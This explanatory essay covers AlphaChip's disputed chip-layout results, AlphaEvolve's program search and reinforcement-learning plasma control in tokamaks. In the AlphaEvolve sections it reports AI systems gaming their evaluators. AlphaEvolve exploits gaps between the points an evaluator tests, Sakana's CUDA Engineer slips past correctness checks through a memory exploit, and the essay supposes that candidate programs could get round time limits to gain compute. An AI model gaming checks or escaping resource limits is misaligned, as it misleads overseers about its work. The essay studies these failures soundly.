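Mirhoseini and colleagues tested AlphaChip on five TPU blocks it had not seen in training. They compared it with RePlAce, a leading academic program, and with the layouts Google's engineers had produced for the previous TPU. AlphaChip did best in all five blocks on one important measure, how late the slowest signal arrives. In the first block, the slowest signal was 84 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) late, compared with 136 for the engineers and 374 for RePlAce. Three of RePlAce's five layouts were unusable.

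The comparison with the engineers was closer on other measures. AlphaChip's wires were shorter in three blocks and slightly longer in two. The engineers did better in three of the five on the total lateness of all late signals. The 2021 paper's phrase "superior or comparable" seems fair. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) goes further and calls the layouts "superhuman".

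The researchers also tried simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. It makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve the score. To avoid getting stuck, it also keeps some changes that worsen the score, but fewer as the search goes on. Even with more computing power than AlphaChip, annealing produced layouts with 14.4% more wire and 24.1% more congestion. Critics soon questioned whether Google had tested the older method fairly.

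### The critics and the reply

TPU designs are secret, so outsiders could not repeat the main test. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) used the code Google had released in 2022 and reconstructed two parts that were not available in readable form. They found that the code differed from Google's paper in several ways. The paper gave both weights in the reward as 0.01, while the code used 0.5 for congestion and 1.0 for density, and Google engineers recommended 0.5 for both. The code also required rough starting positions for the components, which the paper had not mentioned.

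Cheng and colleagues then compared the program with RePlAce, human experts, a commercial tool from Cadence, and a stronger version of annealing. They took this version from an unpublished study by another group at Google, which had claimed that well-implemented annealing beats AlphaChip. They ran 320 copies of the annealing program for 12.5 hours and kept the best result. In their tests, too, annealing generally did better than the program, as did human experts.

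In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) combined the two studies and concluded that Google's method performs worse than human designers, annealing and commercial software. He also argued that errors substantially undermined the integrity of the 2021 paper.

*Nature*, which had published that paper, announced an investigation in September 2023 and had the paper reviewed a second time. A year later the journal published an addendum by the original authors, who also released a version of AlphaChip pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. The authors say a *Nature* editor told them there was "little that actually needs correcting". This answers the charge of serious error well, but outsiders did not get the TPU designs.

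Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied to their critics in more detail that November, in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). Their main objection is that Cheng and colleagues had not pre-trained AlphaChip, which they compare to judging AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go. On one open-source processor, AlphaChip without pre-training took 48 hours to approach what the pre-trained version produced in six. They also say the critics used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, stopped training too soon, and chose designs for older manufacturing technology, in which congestion is less of a problem.

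Goldie and colleagues say that Markov did not disclose in his article that he had helped write the unpublished Google study. They also say that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that a committee at Google had found that the study's experiments did not support its conclusions.

Their best evidence is a blind test Google ran in May 2020. Engineers ranked unlabelled layouts of 20 TPU blocks by their final measurements, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip most often produced the best layout, followed by human experts and then two commercial programs. It beat one of the programs 13 to 4, with three ties, and the other 15 to 1, with four ties. This test used real chips and didn't depend on the proxy. But Google ran it internally, and the authors say software licences prevent them from publishing such comparisons in full.

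Google has also kept using AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues count 10 of its layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the next-generation Trillium, and seven in Google's Axion processors. They argue that Google would not put inferior layouts into a multi-billion-dollar project to protect a research paper, and they recall that the TPU team took a long time to trust the program. The chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its most advanced chips, including one for Samsung phones, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*.

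That is good evidence that AlphaChip is useful to the companies that use it, but weaker evidence that it beats the alternatives, because a design team may adopt a program that is convenient and good enough, and can correct its layouts afterward.

### The second assessment

Cheng and Kahng's group addressed most of these objections in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. They started from Google's pre-trained version, used 256 processes to collect experience, doubled the recommended training time and added designs for 7-nanometre technology. Their AlphaChip run on Google's only public design reached a proxy cost of 0.761 (lower is better), compared with 0.787 in Google's own published run, so they had evidently set it up properly. Annealing reached 0.750 with far less computing.

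The main comparison covered three open-source designs, each in three manufacturing technologies. Annealing achieved the lowest proxy cost of any method in six of the nine cases and produced shorter wires than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven. AlphaChip had less total signal delay than annealing in more than half of the cases. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measurements in five of six cases, and they needed less than 12 hours for each design rather than months. For one of these designs, AlphaChip used the equivalent of about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing about 900, and Cadence's tool fewer than three.

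On the smallest design, the pre-trained versions were no quicker than one trained from scratch, contrary to Google's earlier findings. But on an enlarged design with 532 macros, the pre-trained version succeeded where training from scratch failed.

So the lack of pre-training and the older technology can no longer explain why AlphaChip did poorly in outside tests. It may still do better on TPU blocks, which resemble the blocks it was trained on. Cheng and colleagues also left out a newer option in Google's code that places the standard cells with a better program, because they wanted to test the 2021 claims. According to Goldie and colleagues, another team at Google reproduced the original results before the company released the code. As far as Cheng and colleagues knew, nobody outside Google had published a successful reproduction by November 2025.

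### How well the proxy tracks the finished chip

The dispute also produced unusually good data on what happens when engineers optimize a quick estimate. Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of one 7-nanometre design, all with low proxy costs, and ran them through Cadence's software to get the final measurements. They then calculated Kendall's rank correlation between proxy cost and each final measurement, comparing the layouts two at a time. The correlation is 1 if the layout with the lower proxy cost always has the better final measurement, and 0 if that happens only half the time. If there are no ties, each correlation can be converted into the share of pairs that the proxy puts in the right order.

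| Final measurement | Correlation with proxy cost | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Wire length | 0.402 | 70% |
| Power | 0.320 | 66% |
| Total signal delay | 0.090 | 55% |
| Area | 0.058 | 53% |
| Delay of the slowest signal | 0.051 | 53% |

For timing and area, choosing between two good layouts by their proxy cost is hardly better than tossing a coin.

Goldie and colleagues had criticized a similar test in the 2023 assessment for covering a single design in an old technology and leaving out layouts with high proxy costs. They also noted that weak correlations are common in machine learning, and that developers of another placement program had found that similar proxies do track the final measurements. Leaving out the bad layouts probably did lower the correlation, since a proxy easily separates terrible layouts from decent ones. But a competent program soon has only decent layouts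 to choose from, and the proxy then gives it little help with timing.

One processor design, BlackParrot, shows how far the two can come apart. These are the results of Cheng and colleagues for its 45-nanometre version, in order of proxy cost:

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire length (m) | Power (mW) | Total signal delay (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | 3,013 |
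| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | 1,487 |
| Cadence's tool | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | 356 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | 868 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | 322 |

The human experts had the worst proxy cost but the least delay, while annealing had the best proxy cost but the most delay. This is the most striking of the nine cases, but the gap was smaller for the same design in newer technology. The result weakens part of the case against AlphaChip, because annealing's better proxy cost doesn't necessarily mean it makes better chips.

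Both programs lowered the score by reducing congestion and density, which are real problems in chip design, rather than by exploiting a bug. But they sometimes reduced them by more than the chip needed. On the large 7-nanometre designs, AlphaChip had a better congestion score than the human experts, yet Cadence's software could wire both layouts about equally well. This kind of wasted optimization is harder to spot than an exploited bug because nothing in the layout looks wrong.

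More recent research has focused on the objective. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) points out that a good layout also depends on things like power delivery and the empty margin around each macro. It argues for learning the reward from experts' layouts rather than writing it by hand. *PPAPlace* (2026) develops objectives that span several stages of chip design. With either approach, the program would still be choosing positions on a chip.

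### How much a contested result can carry

AlphaChip does not belong with AlphaZero among the narrow systems that have clearly surpassed people. Google's private evidence favours AlphaChip, but most of the public evidence does not, and Google and its critics tested different chips.

Who is right matters less, though, for what the case shows about planning. If Google is right, a program with a fixed action space beats experts at an engineering task that used to take months. If the critics are right, annealing and Cadence's tool do as well as AlphaChip or better, with no more contact with the outside world than it has. Cadence's tool produced shorter wires than the human experts in all nine of the critics' cases, though the experts' layouts usually had less signal delay. Neither side suggests that a program would need to plan beyond the chip to make a better floorplan.

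The comparison covers only a small part of an engineer's work. AlphaChip did not decide what the chip should compute, how large a block should be or whether to fix a delay by changing the circuit's code (DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has since worked on such code). People also chose the weights in its reward and which of its layouts to manufacture. A program that made all these decisions would have to deal with budgets, deadlines and other people's plans, and it's much less clear that anyone could list its permitted actions in advance.

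Mirhoseini and colleagues hope for a "symbiotic relationship" in which AI improves the hardware it runs on. AlphaChip has already helped design the TPUs that Google uses for its AI models, and acquiring more computing power is a standard example of an instrumental strategy. But AlphaChip works from a netlist and a grid, with no information about what the finished chip will run. Any gain in computing power results from people at Google wanting faster chips.

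Defenders of the claim about open-ended planning can draw a different lesson from the proxy. Before a program could learn floorplanning, people had to replace the real test of a layout with a rough one that lost much of the information about timing, which wasn't necessary for chess or formal proofs. They could still find out afterward what the proxy had missed, because design software can measure a finished layout within days. Where the real test takes years or can't be repeated, as in drug development, a poor proxy could mislead people for much longer.

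## AlphaEvolve and earlier systems that search for programs

AlphaChip can move the parts of a circuit but can't rewrite the code that describes them. DeepMind has also built a series of systems whose candidate solutions are programs. These systems' possible actions are harder to specify than chess moves, which change only the board, because a program can do whatever the computer running it allows.

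### From listed moves to free text

DeepMind first approached the search for algorithms as a game, using AlphaZero's method. AlphaTensor (2022) looked for ways to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers, with as few multiplications as possible. Each move described one multiplication and lowered the score by one point. For 4 × 4 matrices, each move consisted of 48 numbers, each with five allowed values in the standard version, so there were 5<sup>48</sup> possible moves, which is more than 10<sup>33</sup>. AlphaDev (2023) wrote short sorting routines one processor instruction at a time, and its score depended on whether a routine sorted correctly and how fast it ran. Both systems had a fixed action space in the strict sense, because the designers wrote the rule that generated every move.

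Later in 2023, FunSearch replaced the moves with code written by a language model. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used it to find large cap sets, which are sets of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line. It also found better rules for packing items into bins. Google DeepMind (2023) called these the first discoveries on open mathematical problems made with large language models.

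FunSearch changed a single Python function of up to 20 lines, needed millions of suggestions from its language model, and did no better with a larger model. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, edits whole files of hundreds of lines in any programming language. It needs only thousands of suggestions, and its results improve with better models.

### How AlphaEvolve works

To use AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a user writes a complete program, which can be very crude, and marks the blocks of code that the system may change. The user also writes an evaluator, a function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores.

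AlphaEvolve picks one program from its database as the parent and a few others as inspiration. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background the user supplied, such as equations or research papers. A language model then proposes edits, each quoting a passage of the parent's code and giving a replacement. DeepMind used two versions of Gemini, a fast one for many ideas and a stronger one for occasional better ones. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the new program on easy tests, moving on to harder ones only if the results are promising. It stores promising programs in the database with their scores and repeats the process.

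If the database kept only the highest-scoring program, the search would soon get stuck on variations of one idea. AlphaEvolve therefore borrows from two older methods. One divides the programs into separate populations, called islands. The other keeps the best program of each type. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions length and complexity as examples of features that can define a type. A short program that scores 80 can survive alongside a long one that scores 90, and an edited version of the short one may later score 95.

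Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to test what each contributed. Results got clearly worse when the model always received the original program instead of earlier successes, when it received no background information, and when they used only a small model.

AlphaEvolve can also search indirectly. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of connecting 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating any triangle or four-sided loop. An ordinary search adds and removes lines. AlphaEvolve can instead change a program that draws the whole network, which favours regular designs because they take little code to describe. Or it can change a program that searches for good networks, run it for 100 seconds, and score it by the best network it finds. One slow, compute-intensive call to a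 language model then leads to millions of trials that each take little compute. Each new program starts from the best network found so far, so the highest-scoring programs tend to make large improvements early on and fine adjustments later.

Novikov and colleagues call finding an algorithm "only an instrumental goal" when the user wants the object that the algorithm finds. The algorithm is then a subgoal within the task.

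### From 49 multiplications to 48

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is about multiplying matrices. The usual method needs eight multiplications for two 2 × 2 matrices, because each of the four entries in the answer is a sum of two products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) gives the version of his method used in the table. In the table's example, matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and a<sub>12</sub> is the entry in row 1, column 2 of A.

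| Product | Value |
|---|---|
| p<sub>1</sub> = a<sub>11</sub>(b<sub>12</sub> − b<sub>22</sub>) | 1 × (−2) = −2 |
| p<sub>2</sub> = (a<sub>11</sub> + a<sub>12</sub>)b<sub>22</sub> | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| p<sub>3</sub> = (a<sub>21</sub> + a<sub>22</sub>)b<sub>11</sub> | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| p<sub>4</sub> = (a<sub>12</sub> − a<sub>22</sub>)(b<sub>21</sub> + b<sub>22</sub>) | (−2) × 15 = −30 |
| p<sub>5</sub> = (a<sub>11</sub> + a<sub>22</sub>)(b<sub>11</sub> + b<sub>22</sub>) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
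| p<sub>6</sub> = a<sub>22</sub>(b<sub>21</sub> − b<sub>11</sub>) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| p<sub>7</sub> = (a<sub>21</sub> − a<sub>11</sub>)(b<sub>11</sub> + b<sub>12</sub>) | 2 × 11 = 22 |

Adding and subtracting these products gives the entries of the answer. The top left entry is p<sub>5</sub> + p<sub>4</sub> − p<sub>2</sub> + p<sub>6</sub> = 65 − 30 − 24 + 8 = 19, which matches the usual calculation, 1 × 5 + 2 × 7. The top right entry is p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> = 22, the bottom left is p<sub>3</sub> + p<sub>6</sub> = 43, and the bottom right is p<sub>5</sub> + p<sub>7</sub> + p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>3</sub> = 50.

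Strassen's method also works when the entries are matrices, because it never swaps the order of two factors. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so multiplying two of them takes seven block products of seven multiplications each, or 49, compared with 64 for the usual method. Saving one more multiplication matters because larger matrices are split into blocks repeatedly, and the saving applies at every level. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices involves five levels, which takes 49<sup>5</sup>, or about 282 million, multiplications with the 49-multiplication method and about 255 million with a 48-multiplication method.

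AlphaTensor had found a 47-step method, but it works only in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. For ordinary numbers, Novikov and colleagues write that nobody in 56 years had found a method that takes fewer than 49 steps and can be repeated in this way.

AlphaEvolve found the 48 products by improving a program that searches for them. DeepMind's researchers gave it a standard program that starts with random coefficients and adjusts them until the products add up to a correct multiplication. Over 15 rounds of edits, AlphaEvolve changed the starting values, added random noise, and penalized coefficients that were far from whole or half numbers. The evaluator ran each version from many random starts and scored it by the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached them. The evaluator also rounded the coefficients to whole or half numbers so that rounding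 errors couldn't make an incorrect method look exact.

The resulting method uses complex numbers. The researchers' starting program already allowed complex coefficients, so people had included them in the search before AlphaEvolve began. AlphaEvolve beat the previous record for 14 of the 16 matrix sizes in the researchers' main results and equalled it for the other two.

By June 2025, Dumas and colleagues had removed the complex numbers from the 48-step method. A matrix method stays valid if one transforms its inputs in certain ways and reverses the effect on the output, and they found a transformation that left only fractions. Their version works in any number system where division by 2 is possible. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, then found a variant with smaller rounding errors. They also note that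 someone had announced a similar result before AlphaEvolve, though that one needs complex numbers. This weakens DeepMind's claim to be first, but the result itself has held up.

Other groups have built their own versions of the loop, and the method evidently doesn't depend on anything only Google has. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

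### Google's figures for its own computers

Novikov and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve on Google's computing systems. These are the company's own measurements, and outsiders can't check them.

In Google's data centres, a program called Borg assigns jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, those processors go to waste. AlphaEvolve looked for a formula to rank the machines, using a simulator that replayed past workloads as its evaluator. It found

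score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c and m are the shares of a machine's free processing power and free memory that the job would take. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 16 GB free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 8 cores and 80 GB free has c = 0.5 and m = 0.1, and it scores −5.8. Borg therefore picks the first machine, which avoids leaving the second with plenty of free memory but few free cores. Google says the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources.

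The company also reports that AlphaEvolve sped up an important piece of Gemini's training code by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It made another widely used calculation 32% faster on one model. It also removed unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit, though Google's other design tools independently found the same waste. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system reduced surplus writes to storage in Google's Spanner database by 20%.

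AlphaEvolve gives Google more computing power and speeds up the training of the model that writes its edits. As with AlphaChip, though, Google's engineers chose the goals and decided which results to use. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say each round of improvement takes months.

### Sixty-seven problems and some loopholes

In November 2025, Georgiev and Gómez-Serrano, with the mathematicians Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, published a broader test on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. The paper gives no overall percentages. The often-quoted figures of 75% matched and 20% improved come from Novikov and colleagues' earlier test of just over 50 problems.

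Many of the improvements are small. In 11 dimensions, for instance, Novikov and colleagues raised the largest known number of equal spheres that can touch a central one from 592 to 593. Where AlphaEvolve only matched the record, the record may already have been the best possible.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding solutions that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had found because combining the standard ideas takes so much time. They don't recommend it for problems that need deep new insights. It also finds examples, but many problems need a proof that no better example exists. For one family of problems, they used Gemini Deep Think to prove that AlphaEvolve's construction worked and AlphaProof to formalize the proof in Lean. In harder cases from the same family, people had to check the proofs.

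Researchers using AlphaEvolve also saw it raise its score through flaws in the evaluator, which they called a "cheating phenomenon". For example, a problem might require a function that is never negative. A computer can't test every point, so a simple evaluator might test only the whole numbers. The function x(x − 1) passes, since it is 0 at 0 and 1 and positive at every other whole number, but it equals −0.25 at x = ½. If negative values raise the score, the search will tend to find functions that are negative between the tested points. Other loopholes came from evaluations that relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

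In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer, which also combined language models with evolutionary search, could write code for graphics processors that ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard code. Users who tested the code couldn't reproduce the gains, and one measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* records that Sakana then admitted the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code". In a number of cases, this let the code avoid the correctness check. The company apologized, tightened its evaluator and began revising its paper.

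The Sakana case is worse than a gap between test points because the candidate code interfered with the checking itself. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studied this kind of failure across thousands of attempts to optimize code. It reserved some realistic tasks for evaluation, to compare an agent's improvement on its own score with its improvement on those tasks. A user who sees only the score would have trouble telling whether a program is excellent or cheats.

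### What a program can reach

Two limits determine what a system that searches for programs can do. The marked blocks of code determine where the language model may write, and the computer's settings determine what the finished code may access when it runs. Novikov and colleagues count it as an advantage that nobody has to define the allowed edits in advance. Much of the containment therefore has to come from the computer's settings.

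That limit was very tight for Google's scheduling formula. The formula only scores machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad formula could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine without enough memory. Sakana's limit was looser, because the candidate code could exploit the memory that the evaluator used. AlphaEvolve's search programs fall between the two. They can run long calculations using their own methods, but the evaluator measures only the object they produce.

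The loopholes extended no further than these limits. A search that exploits a flaw in how an evaluator tests a function can't reach anything beyond that test, however many candidates it tries. This supports critics of the claim about open-ended planning, since a strong search for unintended solutions can stay inside a small setting. But the people who built these evaluators were specialists working on well-defined problems, and they still hadn't noticed the flaws. In a larger setting, few people could be sure they had closed every gap.

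The 100-second time limit also bears on the third link in the argument, from open-ended search to instrumental strategies. A search program usually finds better solutions if it can run longer or on more processors. If a candidate program could get around its limit, it would probably score higher, and AlphaEvolve would keep it and build on it. The search could therefore produce programs that obtain extra computing power without anyone having given the system that goal. The examples of cheating that Georgiev and colleagues give in their conclusions are of other kinds, but the objective would reward this kind too, and only enforcing the limit prevents it.

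### Is AlphaEvolve still a narrow system?

AlphaEvolve is narrow in two of the three senses. Its training data is broad, but its actions are restricted and it has a narrow objective for each task. It can work on almost any problem that someone can write an evaluator for. Google DeepMind now calls it a "general-purpose system", and Google Cloud has sold access to it since July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists customers who have used it to forecast demand, plan warehouse routes and train financial models.

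The general model in AlphaEvolve does surprisingly little. It receives some programs and their scores, proposes an edit, and has no part in what happens to the edit afterward. Progress over thousands of edits comes from the database and the evaluator, so the model doesn't need to carry out a long plan. Like AlphaProof Nexus, AlphaEvolve is good evidence that people can use a general model's knowledge on hard problems without giving the model a wide choice of actions.

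AlphaEvolve is weaker evidence that narrow models are enough. AlphaTensor could only search for ways to multiply matrices, while AlphaEvolve set more records in that field and also worked on geometry and data centres. It gets better results with better general models, so its users have a reason to keep upgrading the model. But the advantage varies by problem. Georgiev and colleagues used a cheap model to beat a published record on one simple problem for a few dollars, and they found that mixing in a weaker model sometimes helped by adding variety. On a harder problem, the cheap model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions.

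The model inside AlphaEvolve could use a web browser if someone connected it to one, as could the general models that now prove theorems. AlphaEvolve is narrow because of the loop that people have built around the model, and they can widen that loop by changing a few settings. On Google Cloud, customers control part of the loop, since they choose which code AlphaEvolve may change and run the candidate programs on their own computers.

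People also do much of the thinking about what to search for. Georgiev and colleagues could usually set up a problem within a few hours, but they got much better results when an expert in the subject wrote the instructions. In one case, AlphaEvolve improved immediately after being told only that a better solution existed. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which scores would guide it to valid solutions. The two accounts are compatible, since people can need months to discover that an evaluator they wrote in a few hours measures the wrong thing.

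Defenders of the claim can point to that work as the part nobody has yet formalized. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator, which rules out tasks that require experiments by hand. Users can add scores from a language model for qualities that are hard to define, such as a program's simplicity. This extends the method to problems without an exact test, but the search may find programs that score well by exploiting the model's mistakes, as it did with unreliable language models in the mathematical experiments.

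## Controlling the plasma in a fusion reactor

People can check AlphaEvolve's programs before using them, but a controller for a fusion experiment has to adjust the plasma too quickly for anyone to approve its outputs first. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported that a neural network trained in simulation had controlled the plasma in a real machine.

A fusion reactor would produce energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. This requires a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons break away from their atoms. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold the plasma away from the walls of a doughnut-shaped vessel, because contact would cool the plasma and could damage the vessel. Disturbances can grow within milliseconds, and in the worst case the plasma collapses, which physicists call a disruption.

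### Nineteen voltages, ten thousand times a second

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici et al., 2022) reports work on TCV, a research tokamak whose vessel is 1.5 metres high and about half a metre wide. Its coils can hold plasmas of many shapes, which physicists want to compare because a plasma's shape affects how well it keeps its heat and where its exhaust hits the wall.

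The controller reads 92 measurements: 34 of magnetic flux from wire loops, 38 of the local magnetic field from probes, and 20 of the currents in the coils. It also receives the targets for that moment, such as the electric current that should flow through the plasma and the positions of 32 points on its edge. It then sets a voltage for each of 19 coils. It does this 10,000 times a second, so it sets 190,000 voltages in a one-second experiment.

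No sensor directly measures the plasma's shape, so a conventional control system estimates it from magnetic measurements. Several feedback loops then correct the plasma's position, current and shape. Engineers have to do a lot of work on these loops for each new kind of plasma. DeepMind's network replaces all of them with a single calculation from measurements to voltages.

Tall, narrow plasmas keep their heat better but tend to slide up or down into the wall. In the most extreme one Degrave and colleagues tried, a small displacement would grow by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.7 milliseconds. The controller can act only seven times in that interval.

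### Training in a simulator

The simulator calculates how the currents in the coils, the vessel and the plasma influence one another. It leaves out how heat spreads through the plasma, which would take too long to compute. Degrave and colleagues ran 5,000 copies in parallel, and training usually took one to three days.

The researchers trained two networks together. One, the critic, learns to predict how much reward will follow from an action. It can be large and has a memory of earlier measurements, because it runs only during training. The other learns to choose voltages for which the critic predicts a high reward. It has to choose them within 50 microseconds, so it is small, with about 266,000 adjustable numbers.

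The reward combines several objectives, including the plasma's shape, position and current. For each one, the program converts the error into a quality between 0 and 1. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, a follow-up by DeepMind and the Swiss centre, give a formula that amounts to

q = min(1, 2 / (1 + 19<sup>(e − g)/(b − g)</sup>))

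Here e is the error, and the designers choose a good error, g, and a bad error, b. The quality is 1 when e is at or below g, and 0.1 when e equals b. The original settings for shape were g = 0.5 cm and b = 5 cm, so an error of 2 cm has a quality of 0.55. With stricter settings of g = 0 cm and b = 2.5 cm, the same error has a quality of 0.17.

The program then combines the qualities into one reward, giving the most weight to the worst, so the network gains most by improving the objective it does worst on. For example, three equally important objectives with qualities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.63, but their combined reward is only 0.25 under one of the settings that Tracey and colleagues discuss (α = −5).

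The simulator represents the plasma poorly in some known conditions, so Degrave and colleagues ended the simulated run and gave the controller a large negative reward whenever it entered them. The same kind of penalty taught it to stay within operating limits, such as the maximum current in a coil. They also used the reward to compensate for a fault in the real power supplies, which can stick at zero when a coil's current changes direction. They marked currents near zero as undesirable, and the controller learned to raise the voltage so that the current crossed zero without sticking.

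Other differences between the simulator and the machine were harder to predict. The researchers therefore varied the plasma's pressure, its electrical resistance and the distribution of its current between runs, without giving the controller the values. They also added sensor noise and delays. To score well, the controller had to learn voltages that worked across the whole range.

### Shapes on the real machine

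In each experiment, a conventional controller formed the plasma, then handed control at a set time to the trained network, which received no further training. Degrave and colleagues considered errors below 5 kiloamperes in the plasma current and 2 cm in the shape a reasonable target. All the average errors they reported in the text were smaller.

| Plasma | Current error | Shape error |
|---|---|---|
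| Basic test: stretch, move and shut down | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Very tall plasma, 1.9 times as high as it is wide | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| Shape proposed for the ITER reactor, with extra heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| "Negative triangularity", a D shape turned backwards | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| "Snowflake", which spreads the exhaust over more of the wall | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

The researchers calculated the shape errors afterward from magnetic measurements, using a method that is typically accurate to about 1 cm, so differences of a few millimetres are within its typical error.

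The controller also held two plasmas in the vessel at once throughout a 200-millisecond test. Degrave and colleagues think conventional methods could probably do this too, but only after a great deal of engineering. For their own system, they changed the starting conditions and wrote a reward for keeping both plasmas in place as their currents rose.

### Where the simulator stops helping

A simulator is a proxy for the machine, much as AlphaChip's quick estimate was for a finished chip, and a controller can improve in one without improving in the other. Tracey and colleagues tested this by having three controllers hold a simple plasma shape for a second:

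| Controller | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 version | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Improved training | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Improved training and stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The stricter reward halved the error in simulation but brought no improvement on TCV. Each controller was tested in only one experiment, so the third may not have been worse than the second. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's resistance was close to the edge of the range used in training, and that the stricter reward had made the controller less tolerant of such values. They conclude that further work should go into closing the gap between simulator and machine.

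They had more success with the snowflake, where the new controller cut the error in placing the two points that define the shape from 3.66 to 1.74 cm. But the plasma began to oscillate up and down more and more, and ended in a disruption 0.58 seconds after the handover. Degrave and colleagues had warned that training doesn't guarantee that a controller will avoid disruptions, and that a machine that can't tolerate them needs a separate protection system.

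The controllers are also narrower than their robustness suggests. In simulation, Tracey and colleagues tested a controller that scored 98.5 out of 100 on the task it was trained for. When it had to position the same plasma 20 cm lower without further training, it scored 33.5.

The training shortcuts could have led to score exploitation. To save time, Tracey and colleagues split a long experiment into shorter pieces and started some copies of the simulator partway through. The coil currents reset at the start of each piece, so a controller could have learned to drive them recklessly near the end of the previous one. They found no sign of this in simulation or on TCV, probably because other copies still ran the whole experiment.

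### Avoiding tears in the magnetic field

Keeping a plasma going requires avoiding tearing instabilities as well as holding its shape. In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines inside the plasma break and reconnect, which lets energy escape and often leads to a disruption. Higher pressure helps fusion but tends to make tearing more likely. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a controller to balance high pressure against the risk of tearing on DIII-D in San Diego, the largest tokamak in the United States.

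Physics simulations of tearing are far too slow for real-time control. The researchers instead trained a network on past DIII-D experiments to predict the pressure and the likelihood of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead. This network then served as the training environment for the controller, with the reward

R = β<sub>N</sub> if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise

Here β<sub>N</sub> is a standard measure of pressure, T is the predicted likelihood of tearing, from 0 to 1, and k is the highest likelihood the designers will accept. With k = 0.5, a pressure of 2 earns a reward of 2 if T is 0.4, but if T rises to 0.6 the reward drops to −0.1. The controller therefore learns to prioritize keeping T below k over raising the pressure.

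This controller has just two outputs, the total power of the heating beams and one feature of the plasma's shape. DIII-D's existing control system works out the coil currents and the power of each of the eight beams.

Under conventional control at a pressure of 2.3, the plasma tore and was lost. With k set to 0.5, the trained controller kept the plasma stable until the planned end and achieved more pressure over time than a cautious conventional run at 1.7. The predicted likelihood of tearing stayed just below 0.5, but the plasma's survival is better evidence because that prediction came from the network used to train the controller.

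The run with k set to 0.2 ended in a disruption. About 300 milliseconds earlier, the controller called for less beam power to prevent tearing, but the power was already at a minimum that the engineers had set for a different reason and had not included in the training. The controller could not change this limit, and the plasma tore.

Seo and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and describe only a few experiments with the trained controller. Seo told Nuclear Engineering International that they needed more data to show that it works in a variety of situations.

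### Other machines and fusion companies

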